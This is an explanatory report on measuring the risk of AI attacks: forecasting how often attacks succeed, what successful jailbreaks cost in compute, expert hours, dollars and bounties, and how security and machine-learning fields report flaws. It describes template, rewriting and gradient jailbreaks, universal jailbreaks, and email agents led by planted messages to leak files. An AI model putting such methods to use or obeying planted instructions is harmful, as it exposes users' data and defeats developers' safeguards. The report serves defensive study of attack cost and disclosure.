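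In the password experiment, ordinary safety training lowered the worst risk by about as much as the new method, but improved the forecast by a factor of less than six. A developer would therefore have a reason to use the new method if an accurate forecast is useful in itself, for example to decide how widely to release a model. The evidence comes from models of at most 8 billion parameters and mostly from artificial tasks. A model trained on a score may also learn to do well on it without becoming safer. The score covered only the first word of the reply, so Schwarzer and Niekum checked the trained model's longer responses and found no leaks.

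### When attackers change the distribution

All these forecasts assume that future inputs will come from the same distribution as the test inputs, or from one that the developer can sample. Jones and colleagues say that their misuse experiments cover only attackers who don't adapt, and that real attackers may adjust their queries to the model.

A change too small to notice in the test data can make a forecast badly wrong. Suppose one input in a million is now a new attack that always works, and everything else stays the same. A sample of 10,000 inputs would almost certainly look the same as before. But a deployment of ten million inputs would contain about ten of the new attacks, and the highest elicitation probability would be 100%, regardless of the forecast.

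Dziemian and colleagues reran the successful attacks from the Gray Swan competition on the models they had come from, and the attacks on the Claude and GPT models worked again at least half the time. The average attempt on Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded 0.5% of the time, so an attacker who reuses one of the 44 attacks collected against it, on the same model and in the same scenario, succeeds at roughly a hundred times that rate.

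Schwarzer and Niekum tested a milder version of this problem by forecasting from the weakest family of password attacks and checking the result against stronger ones. The squared error of the untrained model's forecast rose from 3.08 to 13.83. Training with the same mismatch corrected most of the increase, but it required examples of the stronger attacks. A developer can collect such examples only for attacks that are already known.

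The forecasts are more useful for harm that arises without an attacker, because most people who use a chatbot aren't trying to break it, and next month's questions will probably resemble this month's. Jones and colleagues suggest taking test queries from past use or a small trial release, and updating the forecast while the model is in service. If the riskiest queries appear well above the line, the developer has reason to suspect that people are using the model in a new way or that someone has found a new attack. For an agent with access to a company's files, however, the first such query may already have caused a theft.

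## The cost of a successful attack

Suppose two testers each get an email agent to send out a private file. One copies an attack from a public forum in ten minutes, and the other spends a year and a million dollars developing one. Both have proved that an attack exists. But anyone could carry out the first, while few criminals would spend a million dollars on one company's files.

The cost of a successful attack is worth reporting alongside the success rate and the exploit, because a defender can compare the cost with what an attacker stands to gain.

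### The work factor

Trying every key is certain to break almost any cipher, so cryptographers have always had to consider how much effort an attack takes. A 128-bit key has 2¹²⁸ possible values, and an attacker would find the right one after trying about half of them on average. At a trillion keys a second, that would take about five billion billion years. Cryptographers call the effort needed to break a system its work factor, and they trust a cipher when its work factor is far beyond any attacker's means.

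*Risk Under Pressure* (Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues, 2026) argues that tests of language models should measure the effort a successful attack takes. If one model complies with a harmful request immediately and another refuses nine times before complying, both have an attack success rate of 100% at ten tries, although the second took ten times the effort. Real attackers have limited budgets and look for a good return, so the paper recommends that defenders try to make attacks too expensive rather than aim for perfect robustness.

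An attacker who thinks this way will go ahead only if

p × G > C + q × L

Here p is the probability of success, G is what success is worth to the attacker, C is the money and effort the attack takes, q is the probability of getting caught, and L is the loss from being caught. A defender can make the attack unprofitable by raising C or q, even if p never reaches zero. Tests in which attackers have practically unlimited resources leave C out by design.

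An attack's success rate and the cost of each attempt give a rough price for a successful attack. If each attempt costs c and succeeds independently with probability p, the first success costs c/p on average. At one cent per attempt and a success rate of 0.1%, that is $10, which would not deter someone who wants a file worth $10,000. In its own tests of cyber jailbreaks, OpenAI found that its newer model Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. If every request that was not refused succeeded, an attacker would need about 12 attempts per success against Astra and 2.4 against Sol, so a success against Astra would cost about five times as much, but possibly still only a few cents.

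### Compute to reach 50% risk

Ehghaghi and colleagues measure an attack's compute, the number of arithmetic operations it requires. Running a model with N parameters on L tokens (pieces of text) takes about 2 × N × L operations. They add up the operations for the model under attack, any model that helps write the attack, and the judge.

Three attacks were tested. A template attack places the request inside one of eight prewritten templates that disguise it, chosen at random for each try. In a rewriting attack, a second model uses each refusal to improve the request. A gradient attack uses the target model's internal parameters to build a string of characters that makes the target more likely to comply, testing 128 candidate strings at every step.

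Each attack got up to ten tries at each of 200 harmful requests and stopped when it succeeded. For each number of tries allowed, the researchers plotted the average compute spent per request against the share of requests on which the attack had succeeded. The compute at which this risk-compute curve reaches 50% gives a single figure for comparing models.

They tested ten open models with at most 8 billion parameters. Three were sizes of the same model, Qwen2.5, with these results (compute is in trillions of operations per request):

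| Parameters | Template attack: success rate | Template attack: compute to 50% | Gradient attack: success rate | Gradient attack: compute to 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 99% | 8.2 | 99% | 20.0 |
| 3 billion | 98% | 13.4 | 81% | 173.7 |
| 7 billion | 94% | 22.8 | 73% | 399.7 |

The template attack succeeds almost equally often on the smallest and largest models. But reaching 50% risk with it costs about 2.8 times as much on the largest model as on the smallest, and about 20 times as much with the gradient attack.

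Most of that twentyfold increase probably comes from the compute needed to run a larger model, rather than from better resistance. The gradient attack uses most of its compute to run the target, and a model with 14 times as many parameters needs 14 times as much compute for the same text. In the template attack, much of the compute goes to the judge, which needs the same amount whatever the target, so the increase is smaller. The gradient attack's lower success rate on the 7-billion-parameter model shows that this model was more resistant, but by less than a factor of 20.

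The exact figures are also doubtful. The paper's formula and text lengths imply that a single check by the judge should take at least 29 trillion operations, more than the reported total for the template attack on any of the three models. Including that much computation for judging would probably make the ratios between models smaller.

On the 7-billion-parameter model, the gradient attack costs about 18 times as much as the template attack, so an attacker trying to spend the least would choose the template attack. An untested attack could be cheaper still, and one is more likely to exist because none of the three tested attacks was adapted to a particular defence. A measured cost is therefore only an upper limit on the cost of the cheapest attack, just as a measured success rate is a lower limit on the best attacker's success rate.

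All these attacks cost little money. A full run of the gradient attack took at most about ten hours on one graphics processor (GPU), or three minutes per request. If the GPU rents for $2 an hour, each request costs at most about ten cents, so a twentyfold increase to that price will not deter anyone.

The cost also depends on the kind of harm. Ehghaghi and colleagues tested a version of another small model, Qwen3-4B, with extra safety training. With the template attack, reaching 50% risk cost about five times as much for harassment and bullying requests as for cybercrime requests. An average over all requests would hide how much lower the cost is for someone who wants help breaking into computers. The extra training made the template and rewriting attacks more expensive, but the gradient attack, which never reached 50% risk on the original model, reached it on the version with extra training.

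### Expert hours to a universal jailbreak

Expertise is often the scarce resource in attacks on well-defended commercial models. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* therefore reports how long the institute's experts took to find a universal jailbreak, which works across many harmful requests. The experts have found one for every system they have tested.

Experts needed 10 minutes to break one leading model's safeguards against biological misuse, and over 7 hours, about 40 times as long, to break those of another released six months later. Biological misuse is one of the most heavily defended areas. The experts used an already public attack on the earlier model but had to invent a new one for the later model, so the factor of 40 compares the time needed to apply a known attack with the time needed to discover one. The increase still reflects real progress, since the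 later model couldn't be broken so easily, and the institute expects that a novice would need far longer than 7 hours.

The progress is uneven. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk about the institute's work, Davies described a model that took about five hours to jailbreak for biological misuse and ten minutes for other harms. Recent models from different companies took between 30 minutes and five hours. Davies called time "a pretty rough metric", and it depends heavily on who is attacking.

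In 2026, the institute could still develop jailbreaks within hours. According to The Decoder, it took six hours to develop a jailbreak of GPT-5.5 that worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI had supplied. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports that the institute found universal cyber jailbreaks in every round of testing, often within hours. OpenAI worked to fix each one, but the institute expected to find more. Its testers could see the exact policy wording, the safety monitor's reasoning and the filters' results. A real attacker of equal skill would have none of this information and would probably need longer.

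OpenAI focuses on universal jailbreaks because a serious cyberattack requires dozens to hundreds of exchanges with the model. It argues that if each exchange needed its own jailbreak, the attacker's effort would grow exponentially. This is true only if each failure forces the attacker to start over. Suppose an attack has 20 steps, and each needs a jailbreak that works half the time. An attacker who can retry a failed step needs about 40 attempts in total, while one who must start over after every failure needs about two million. A safeguard that makes attackers lose their progress, such as closing their account, is therefore much more valuable than one that only blocks a single reply.

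### A price in dollars

*AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026) estimates the cost in dollars. The researchers, from the nonprofit FAR.AI, collected 67 building blocks of jailbreaks, mostly from public sources, and combined them at random into 1,000 attacks. They called an attack universal if it worked on at least 75% of the requests in one of five fields, such as chemical weapons or hacking. To save money, they tried every attack on eight requests per field, then tested the promising ones on 24 more, and tested those that still did well on the full set of 72.

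Researchers found 63 universal jailbreaks for Grok 4.5, at an average cost of about $58 each, and 18 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, at about $278 each. They found none for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, so they calculated only a statistical lower limit on the cost. FAR.AI's announcement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), gives this limit as more than $14,000.

That limit applies only to this way of searching. Timm and colleagues left out attacks that learn from the target's replies. In tests that OpenAI reported the same month, the UK AI Security Institute's experts broke GPT-5.6's cyber safeguards within hours. Even at $500 an hour, ten hours of work would cost $5,000. The experts had privileged access, so this isn't a reliable estimate of an outsider's cost, but it shows that $14,000 is not a minimum for every method.

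The announcement overstates the result by saying that $58 was enough for an attack that worked in every field. The technical report counts an attack as successful if it worked in any one of the five fields, and even its expert-built attacks included no universal jailbreak of Grok 4.5 for biology.

The low price still matters to people who use neither Grok nor Gemini. Someone who wants help with a weapon can try several models and use the one that is cheapest to attack, so they pay only the lowest price on the list. This assumes that the model's answers are good enough, and Timm and colleagues did not check the answers for accuracy.

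### What an unclaimed bounty shows

Some developers offer a bounty to anyone who finds and reports a flaw. *The potential value of AI safety bug bounty programs* lists two Anthropic offers for universal jailbreaks, one of up to $15,000 in August 2024 and a later one of up to $35,000. OpenAI's *GPT-5 Bio Bug Bounty Program* (2025) offered $25,000 for the first single prompt that got the model to answer all ten of the program's biological and chemical safety questions. The first team to do it with several prompts would get $10,000, so OpenAI valued one reusable attack much more than a collection of separate ones.

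The prize for GPT-5.5 was again $25,000, this time for five biosafety questions (heise online, *OpenAI launches bug bounty program for biosafety*). In July 2026, OpenAI raised it to $50,000 for both GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 and made the programme permanent (OpenAI, 2026). OpenAI didn't say in its announcement whether anyone had won the earlier prizes.

A $25,000 prize for a jailbreak can go unclaimed even if finding one would cost much less than $25,000, because researchers have to decide whether to take part before they know whether they will win. Someone with a 10% chance of winning can expect to win $2,500 on average. If their time is worth $200 an hour, that covers about 12 hours of work. A jailbreak that would take them 20 hours, or $4,000 worth of work, would not be worth attempting at that prize, but it would be if the prize were doubled.

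An unclaimed bounty is thus another failed search, and its value as evidence depends on how many skilled people looked and for how long. Outsiders usually can't find this out. OpenAI, for example, chooses participants from applicants and requires them to sign a confidentiality agreement, and Anthropic's programme has similar restrictions. A developer could make the result much more informative by publishing the number of participants, the hours they spent and any partial successes.

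A claimed prize is easier to interpret, because it proves that at least one person could find a jailbreak and thought the chance of that reward worth the effort. But it can't be used to infer the going rate among criminals, who may earn more by keeping a jailbreak than by reporting it. Public contests have the same limitation. Kahn (2026), in *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest*, reports $300,000 in prizes for jailbreaking leading companies' models, but that is the budget for a whole contest, not the price of one attack.

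### First discovery and reuse

Expert hours and bounties mostly measure the cost of finding an attack for the first time, and using it again can be far cheaper. If discovery costs F and each use costs u, the average cost over n uses is

cost per use = F/n + u

An attack that costs $14,000 to discover and ten cents to use averages $1.50 per use over 10,000 uses. People who copy it pay no discovery cost.

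Publication can quickly make an attack much easier to repeat. FAR.AI estimates in its announcement that anyone could find the building blocks of some of its successful attacks in about fifteen minutes with a search engine. But developers block prompts that circulate widely, so Timm and colleagues expected exact copies to work less well. They kept the idea behind each published attack and wrote a new version. Reusing an attack therefore often takes some work to adapt it.

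Criminals can also buy hacking tools built on jailbroken models, so they don't need to know how to jailbreak a model themselves. *Russian Hacker Turns Jailbroken Claude Into Pentest Platform* (Mascellino, 2026) describes a commercial tool that a Russian-speaking developer called Trim built on jailbroken Claude models.

Automation lowers the cost of finding attacks. In February 2026 the UK AI Security Institute announced a technique that automatically generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems, replacing some expert time with compute. Attackers can also develop an attack on a cheaper model and then use it on the target. In one experiment by Ehghaghi and colleagues, strings built with the gradient attack on a small open model worked on 15% of requests to a larger one. However, the success rate soon stopped rising, so more compute would not have made the attack reliable.

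A cost estimate should include a date and specify whether it covers discovering an attack or reusing one. *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* (Ferreira, 2026) reports that the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, has proposed grading jailbreaks partly by how easy they are to deploy. Ease of deployment is closer to the cost of reuse, which matters more once an attack is public.

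### Skill and the risk of being caught

Compute is a poor measure of cost when skill can replace it. Besides their random attacks, Timm and colleagues tested 500 that one experienced red-teamer had assembled from the same building blocks. Of these, 385 (77%) were universal jailbreaks for Grok 4.5, compared with 6.3% of the random attacks. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, the figures were 46% and 1.8%. The expert's attacks were about 12 times as likely to work on Grok and 26 times as likely on Gemini, but an attacker without that experience would have to pay for it or spend time acquiring it. The $58 estimate also assumes that the attacker already has FAR.AI's software.

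According to OpenAI's system card, the company used over 700,000 GPU hours to search automatically for universal jailbreaks of GPT-5.6. With the best one it found, the model completed 10% of a set of hacking tasks under the initial safeguards, and none after OpenAI improved them. Testers from the UK AI Security Institute, who had inside knowledge of the safeguards, often needed only hours to find jailbreaks that seemed to leave the model's hacking ability intact. The tests differed too much for an exact comparison, but a long automated search doesn't prove that a skilled attacker would need a lot of effort.

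Neither compute nor FAR.AI's dollar figures include the attacker's risk of being caught, which helps the defender. About one in 16 random attacks was a universal jailbreak for Grok 4.5. The first stage of FAR.AI's search used 40 requests per attack, so an attacker who copied it would send around 640 requests for help with weapons or hacking before finding a universal jailbreak. If the developer noticed one in five failed attacks and permanently banned the attacker, the chance of ever finding one would fall to about 25%.

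OpenAI reviews accounts that repeatedly trigger its monitors and can restrict or ban them. These measures don't apply to models with public weights, and the UK AI Security Institute points out that basic techniques can cheaply remove such models' trained refusals.

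## How security and machine learning publish their findings

Suppose a researcher finds a programming mistake in the email agent's mail connector, the software that fetches messages and attachments. The mistake lets anyone download another customer's files by changing a number in a web address. Within a few months, it will probably have a catalogue number, a severity score and a fix. If the researcher instead finds that the agent obeys one planted email in fifty, that finding is more likely to be reported as a percentage in a table.

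### A software flaw from report to advisory

In coordinated disclosure, a researcher who finds a security flaw first tells the vendor privately and agrees to wait, typically a few months, before publishing. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026), in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*, describe this practice as a hard-won compromise between researchers and vendors. If the flaw affects several companies' products, the researcher can report it to CERT/CC, a coordination centre at Carnegie Mellon University that has taken such reports since 1988 and works with all the affected vendors on a fix.

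The report usually includes a proof of concept, which is a worked exploit kept as small and harmless as possible. Here it could be a short program that downloads one test file. Once the vendor runs it and sees the file arrive, the two sides don't need to argue about whether the flaw exists.

The flaw then gets a CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures) identifier, such as CVE-2025-32711 for EchoLeak, which gives vendors, customers and scanning programs a common way to refer to it. An analyst scores the severity separately. The vendor's programmers add the missing check, confirm that the proof of concept now fails, and release an update. The vendor then publishes an advisory listing the affected and repaired versions, so customers can tell whether their copy still has the flaw.

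### How CVSS scores severity

The usual severity score is the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which runs from 0 to 10. In version 3.1, the analyst answers eight multiple-choice questions, and each answer has a fixed numerical value. An attacker can exploit the connector over the internet (0.85), without special conditions (0.77), an account (0.85) or any action by the victim (0.85). The flaw exposes all the files (0.56) but doesn't let the attacker alter them (0) or shut the service down (0). The eighth answer is that the damage stays within the connector, which selects this version of the formula:

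exploitability = 8.22 × 0.85 × 0.77 × 0.85 × 0.85 ≈ 3.89

impact = 6.42 × [1 − (1 − 0.56) × (1 − 0) × (1 − 0)] ≈ 3.60

base score = exploitability + impact, rounded up to one decimal place = 7.5

A score of 7.5 counts as "high". If the victim had to click something, the last 0.85 would become 0.62 and the score would fall to 6.5, or "medium".

None of the eight answers behind a CVSS base score depends on how many attackers know about the flaw or want to use it. The US National Vulnerability Database's *Vulnerability Metrics* warns that CVSS "is not a measure of risk". CVSS also has no field for a success rate. An analyst can only rate attack complexity "low" or "high", so a planted email that works once in fifty tries could get the same score as one that works every time.

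### Adding likelihood and observed use

Two other sources supply information that the base score leaves out. The Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS) gives each flaw a daily estimate of the probability that someone will exploit it in the next 30 days. The Known Exploited Vulnerabilities (KEV) catalogue lists flaws that attackers have already used. The US cybersecurity agency CISA created it in 2021 and ordered federal agencies to patch the listed flaws by set deadlines, according to SecurityWeek's *CISA Directs Federal Agencies to Prioritize Security Patches Based on Risk*.

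The most common criticism of CVSS is that it doesn't predict exploitation. *When Cyber Scoring Systems Diverge* (2026) cites a comparison of about 132,000 CVSS scores with 270,000 EPSS records that found no clear correlation. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* cites research in which choosing flaws to fix by CVSS alone was no better than choosing at random. This is a serious objection to using CVSS to decide what to patch first, as many organisations have done, but a weaker objection to the score itself. CVSS measures how bad an attack would be, and a flaw can be severe even if no one has exploited it.

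Other criticisms of the CVSS score do apply. *Ties at the Top* (2026) notes that evaluators have given the same flaws different scores, and recommends recording who produced each score. *On Predicting Vulnerability Severity Using In-Context Learning* (2026) cites evidence that about half of real-world exploits happen before a CVSS score is available.

EPSS and KEV also have gaps. *When Cyber Scoring Systems Diverge* reports that only 19.9% of the flaws that later appeared in KEV had ever had an EPSS score above 0.5, and more than 22% had no score at all before exploitation. The missing scores are a real problem, but the 19.9% is weaker evidence against EPSS than it looks. If 1,000 flaws each had a 10% chance of exploitation and attackers used 100 of them, scores of 0.1 would be accurate, yet none of the exploited flaws would have scored above 0.5.

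KEV covers only confirmed cases, so attackers may still be exploiting a flaw that isn't on it. According to *GitHub Engagement Signals for CVE Prioritization* (2026), the security company VulnCheck keeps a broader list of 4,599 exploited flaws that includes CISA's. The date on a KEV entry is when CISA listed the flaw, which may be well after the first attack. VulnCheck's figures for the first half of 2026, reported by The Decoder, show that attackers had exploited about 23% of the flaws on or before the day of disclosure.

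In June, CISA (2026) told federal agencies to set patching priorities by four factors: whether the system is exposed to the internet, whether the flaw is in KEV, whether an attacker can automate the exploit, and how much control a successful attack gives. The last factor measures severity, which no longer decides the order by itself, and agencies no longer have to use CVSS to set priorities. Infosecurity Magazine's *CISA Orders Agencies to Patch by Risk, Not Severity* reports that agencies have three days to repair the most dangerous flaws and must also check whether an intruder has already got in.

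### How cryptographers report an attack

Cryptographers usually report how much computation an attack needs compared with the best earlier one. In July 2026, The Hacker News (2026) covered an attack that Anthropic's model Mythos Preview had developed against HAWK, a candidate for a US digital-signature standard. Anthropic estimated that recovering a key for the smallest version, HAWK-256, now takes about 2³⁸ steps instead of 2⁶⁴. For HAWK-512, the estimate fell from 2¹⁵⁰ elementary operations to 2¹⁰⁸, which is still far more than any attacker could perform.

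Anyone who ran the old and new attacks on HAWK-512 would have measured a 0% success rate both times, although the new attack needs about four trillion times less computation. A cryptographer would still take the new attack seriously, because it shows that the scheme has a smaller safety margin than people thought.

The lattice results of November 2026 required even more careful reading. Lattice cryptography relies on the difficulty of finding particular points in a lattice, a regular grid, with hundreds of dimensions. It is a leading type of post-quantum cryptography, which is meant to withstand future quantum computers. Anthropic gave its findings to several cryptographers on 16 November, and their panel, the Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG), published an assessment two weeks later.

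CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) describes the main result as a quantum algorithm for certain problems on module lattices, which have extra algebraic structure that makes cryptography more efficient. If n is the size of each structured component and the number of components stays fixed, the running time is

n^O(log n)

This is called quasi-polynomial growth, which is faster than any fixed power of n but much slower than an exponential such as 2ⁿ. The O notation leaves out a constant that can determine whether an attack is practical. As a simplified example, a time of n^(c × log₂ n) equals 2^(c × (log₂ n)²). With n = 256, the size used in the US standards ML-KEM and ML-DSA, this is 2^(64c). The attack would take 2⁶⁴ steps if c were 1 and 2¹⁰²⁴ if c were 16, although the growth formula is the same in both cases.

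CIRG therefore estimated how many quantum operations the new algorithm would need to break the actual standards. Even under assumptions that favour the attacker, 2¹⁰⁰⁰ operations would be far too few to break the smallest versions of ML-KEM and ML-DSA. Earlier attacks need far fewer operations and are already hopelessly impractical. The standards also gain strength by adding components while keeping n at 256, whereas the new algorithm's advantage appears as n grows.

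The panel concluded that the attack falls far short of compromising either standard. It also thought it reasonable to expect improvements in the near future, but left open whether they would make the standards easier to break. In *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results* (Ryan, 2026), the security company Trail of Bits advised users to change nothing for now, but said that cryptographers should reassess the strength of the standards' keys. On 3 December, NIST (2026) said that it had assessed the results and remained confident in its post-quantum standards.

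Anthropic had also looked for better attacks that don't need a quantum computer, and for better quantum attacks on unstructured lattices, but had found none on mainstream systems. CIRG counted these failed searches, together with new theoretical results, as meaningful evidence that the unstructured systems are secure. It urged AI laboratories to publish what they tried, which systems resisted and how much effort they spent on each. Readers need those facts to judge any failed search, including a red team's.

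Cryptographers usually publish their attacks, but they can't always do so. In a joint statement with OpenAI on 5 December, Anthropic (2026) disclosed that both companies had found separate weaknesses in cryptography that protects the internet today. They had reported the details to the US government but did not publish them. The companies say the weaknesses do not affect NIST's post-quantum standards and pose no immediate threat to the public, but outsiders can't check these claims without the details. Replacing cryptography takes much longer than installing an update, and the two companies don't expect to finish moving their own systems to the new standards until the first half of 2027.

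### Benchmarks, leaderboards and system cards

Machine-learning researchers more often publish a score for a whole model. They run several models on a set of test prompts and publish a table of averages. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*, from the industry consortium MLCommons, describes one such benchmark. Annotators give each response two grades, one for how far it legitimises a harmful act and one for how far it enables it. A separate set of rules turns the grades into a verdict of "violating" or "non-violating", and the benchmark reports the share of responses that are violating. Keeping the grades separate from the rules lets MLCommons change the threshold without grading every response again. But someone who sees only the final percentage can't tell which responses failed or by how much.

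A leaderboard also ranks the models, as FAR.AI did with four in *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*. The ranking makes it easier to choose between products, but it doesn't identify flaws for engineers to fix. The security system's catalogue describes thousands of individual flaws, but without the number of attempted attacks, it can't show how often attacks on a given product succeed.

A system card combines many such results in one document, and the developer decides what to include. The cards that Anthropic and OpenAI published in the summer of 2026 are useful in different ways:

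| | Anthropic, Claude Opus 5 | OpenAI, GPT-5.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Attackers | An automated attacker for prompt injection, with practice on the coding scenarios | An automated attacker for prompt injection; automated and expert searches for jailbreaks |
| Attempts | Up to 200 per scenario | Over 700,000 GPU hours in the automated jailbreak search |
| Failures | Share of attempts and share of scenarios | Share of prompt-injection attempts; universal jailbreaks found in every round of expert testing |

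Readers can use Anthropic's figures to estimate what a persistent attacker would achieve with prompt injection. OpenAI's 3.77% figure for indirect prompt injection doesn't support such an estimate, but its system card does describe how hard people and machines searched for jailbreaks. Neither kind of result can be converted into the other. Google offers even less to compare, since VentureBeat's June 2026 survey found no published prompt-injection benchmark for its Gemini models.

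Comparisons by outsiders can make the problem worse. In an earlier table of system-card results, VentureBeat put one-attempt success rates of 4.7% for Claude Opus 4.5, 89% for GPT-5 and 5% for o1 in the same row. The Opus 4.5 figure comes from a prompt-injection benchmark, the GPT-5 figure from outside companies' attacks before OpenAI patched the model, and the o1 figure from a test of requests for malicious code. VentureBeat warns that the developers' methods make direct comparison difficult, but a reader who saw only the row would conclude that GPT-5 was about twenty times as vulnerable as Opus 4.5. VentureBeat adds that GPT-5's rate fell below 1% within two weeks of patching.

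### Why the two fields have different customs

Programmers can usually fix software flaws individually. A missing check caused the flaw in the mail connector, and adding it closes that route to every attacker without changing how the rest of the program works. So it makes sense to give such a flaw its own name and track it until every customer has the update.

No single line of code makes a language model obey instructions planted in an email. Its response depends on billions of numbers that also determine everything else it does, and partly on chance. The developer can retrain the model or add a filter, but then has to measure how much that helped. When Amazon researchers reported a way around the safeguards of Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, Anthropic trained a new filter that blocked the technique in over 99% of cases, according to Resilient Cyber. That left an attack success rate of up to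 1%, whereas a software vendor would have announced the version in which the flaw was fixed.

Counting the flaws is just as difficult. If a thousand rewordings of one email all succeed as attacks, they could count as a thousand flaws or one. If the developer's filter stops 900 of them, it is unclear whether the flaw is still there. Reporting the percentage of attacks that succeed avoids these questions, which is partly why machine-learning researchers prefer it.

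Google gives a similar reason for leaving jailbreaks out of its vulnerability programme, saying that fixing them "requires long-term, cross-disciplinary efforts". It asks users to report bad responses through buttons in its products. Barton-Cooper and Gleave disagree, because some defences let a developer block a whole class of jailbreaks after seeing a few examples. They also found that researchers can't describe their method of attack through Google's buttons. Even if Google is right that repairs are slow, it would benefit from knowing which attacks work.

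The difference between the fields has exceptions. Programmers have known about SQL injection for decades and still haven't eliminated it, though they can fix each instance. When a model is part of a product, security people can treat a successful prompt injection as a flaw in that product. *Where Do LLM-based Systems Break?* (2026) uses two such flaws with CVE identifiers, one for direct and one for indirect injection, to estimate how easily someone could attack a medical assistant.

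### Flaw reports for AI systems

A reporting system for AI has to cover failures that are not security vulnerabilities. In *FLARE-AI*, Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026) define a "flaw" as any conditions or behaviours that allow a violation of a safety, security or similar policy, whether or not anyone intended or suffered harm. Part of this definition comes from their 2025 proposal for reporting flaws in general-purpose AI.

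A survey of twelve existing reporting systems found little agreement on what a report should contain. OpenAI's form for security flaws has seven fields, while the one from MITRE ATLAS, a public catalogue of attacks on AI, has 53. Developers said they need to know the model, its version, and how and from where the reporter accessed it, but most forms ask only for the model's name. Without the other details, a developer may be unable to reproduce the failure. Only three of the twelve systems let people report anonymously.

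The FLARE-AI reporting system requires six fields and shows further questions only when they are relevant. One report can go to several developers, incident databases and CERT/CC. This would help most with attacks that work on many models. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* notes that attacks that succeeded on the more robust models were particularly likely to work on the weaker ones, but not the reverse. Someone who breaks a well-defended model therefore has good reason to warn other developers.

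Carnegie Mellon University says that CERT/CC can review reports from FLARE-AI, arrange disclosure and issue CVE identifiers. Some AI flaws would then go through the same process as the mail connector flaw. But when FLARE-AI launched in July 2026, Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre (2026) called it a demo that delivered reports to only a few organisations, in *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One*. Its design drew on advice from 49 experts, which is some evidence that people would find it usable, but not that developers will fix flaws faster.

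Barton-Cooper and Gleave point out that the confidentiality agreements in OpenAI's and Anthropic's bounty programmes may also prevent a researcher from warning a second developer about the same attack. Anthropic's newer programme for cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5 has no such agreement and explicitly allows reports to other vendors. Reports to other developers may go unanswered. Barton-Cooper sent SpaceXAI evidence of a universal jailbreak in October 2025, including instructions for a chemical weapon, and received only an automated reply.

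### Severity scales for jailbreaks and prompt injection

Existing severity scores don't separate jailbreaks well. *LLM in the Middle* (2025) scored threats to language-model systems with CVSS and with a method from the security nonprofit OWASP. Six threats were "critical" by OWASP's method and none by CVSS. Most of the jailbreaks got the same severity, because CVSS offers only three levels for each kind of impact and the researchers answered its questions the same way for nearly every jailbreak.

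The Fable 5 case showed why a better scale would be useful. After the Amazon report, the US government imposed export controls that led Anthropic to suspend the model worldwide. Anthropic then found that several less capable models, including Claude Haiku 4.5, could reproduce the demonstrations. The exploit was real, but the two sides had no agreed way to discuss how much it added to what attackers could already do.

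Anthropic has since drafted a Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale with partners including Amazon, Microsoft and Google. A grader scores four things: how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of task it works on, how little effort it takes to use, and how easy it is to find. The total gives a level from CJS-0 to CJS-4, and each level is meant to be several times as serious as the one below. Graders can raise the level if it seems too low, but they can't lower it. A jailbreak that gives an attacker nothing new is rated CJS-0 regardless of the other three criteria.

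Anthropic gives the example of a jailbreak that gets a model to find Log4Shell, a flaw in widely used software. The jailbreak would have been severe in December 2021, when Anthropic assumes no other tool could find the flaw. Every scanner now detects Log4Shell, so the same jailbreak would be CJS-0 today. A CJS level therefore needs a date, just as an estimate of attack cost does.

Adding the scores is reasonable if each extra point multiplies the danger by about the same factor, since adding logarithms multiplies the underlying quantities. Anthropic's draft illustrates the scale with examples but doesn't test that assumption, or whether independent graders would choose the same level. Graders still sometimes disagree on CVSS scores after two decades of use. Resilient Cyber also objects that the scale ignores where the model is in use. The same jailbreak is far more dangerous in an agent that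 controls a company's servers than in a customer-service chatbot.

OWASP is developing AIVSS, a scoring system for agents that is meant to help organisations decide whether to keep using an agent, restrict it or withdraw it. An article in Resilient Cyber describes OWASP as a better owner for a common scale than the companies whose models the scale would grade. Those companies would have a conflict of interest, but the article's author is also a founding member of the AIVSS project.

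*Beyond Attack-Success Rate* (2026), which grades agents by the harm in their recorded actions, provides some evidence about reliability. Three language models applied the scale, and each gave the exact reference grade more than 85% of the time. Their agreement with one another was 0.91 on a standard measure where 1 is perfect. But all three missed every case of escalation, in which an agent sent something to an outsider and a later step made the harm worse. They graded the worst single action, so they gave these cases level 4 instead of level 6. Despite the judges' agreement, a developer who used them to decide which failures to repair first would have ranked the escalating attacks too low.

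## Which evidence serves which decision

Suppose a company is choosing between two products, A and B, to replace its email agent. A tester has run two groups of attacks on both. A nuisance attack makes the agent send junk mail, which costs the company about $100 to clear up. A severe attack steals files, leaves a ransom demand and costs the company about $1 million.

| | Nuisance attacks that succeed | Severe attacks that succeed | Average with equal weights |
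|---|---|---|---|
| Product A | 5% | 0.01% | 2.5% |
| Product B | 1.8% | 0.2% | 1.0% |

Anyone who looked only at the averages would buy B. But the company needs to know how much money it is likely to lose, and that depends on how often attackers will try each kind of attack and what each success costs. It expects 10,000 attempts a year, of which 9,900 are nuisance attacks and 100 are severe:

expected loss with A = 9,900 × 5% × $100 + 100 × 0.01% × $1,000,000 = $49,500 + $10,000 = $59,500

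expected loss with B = 9,900 × 1.8% × $100 + 100 × 0.2% × $1,000,000 = $17,820 + $200,000 = $217,820

A is a much better buy than B, although attacks on A succeed more often. Weighting the attacks by frequency but not by cost would have made B look even better, with a success rate of about 1.8%, compared with 5% for A.

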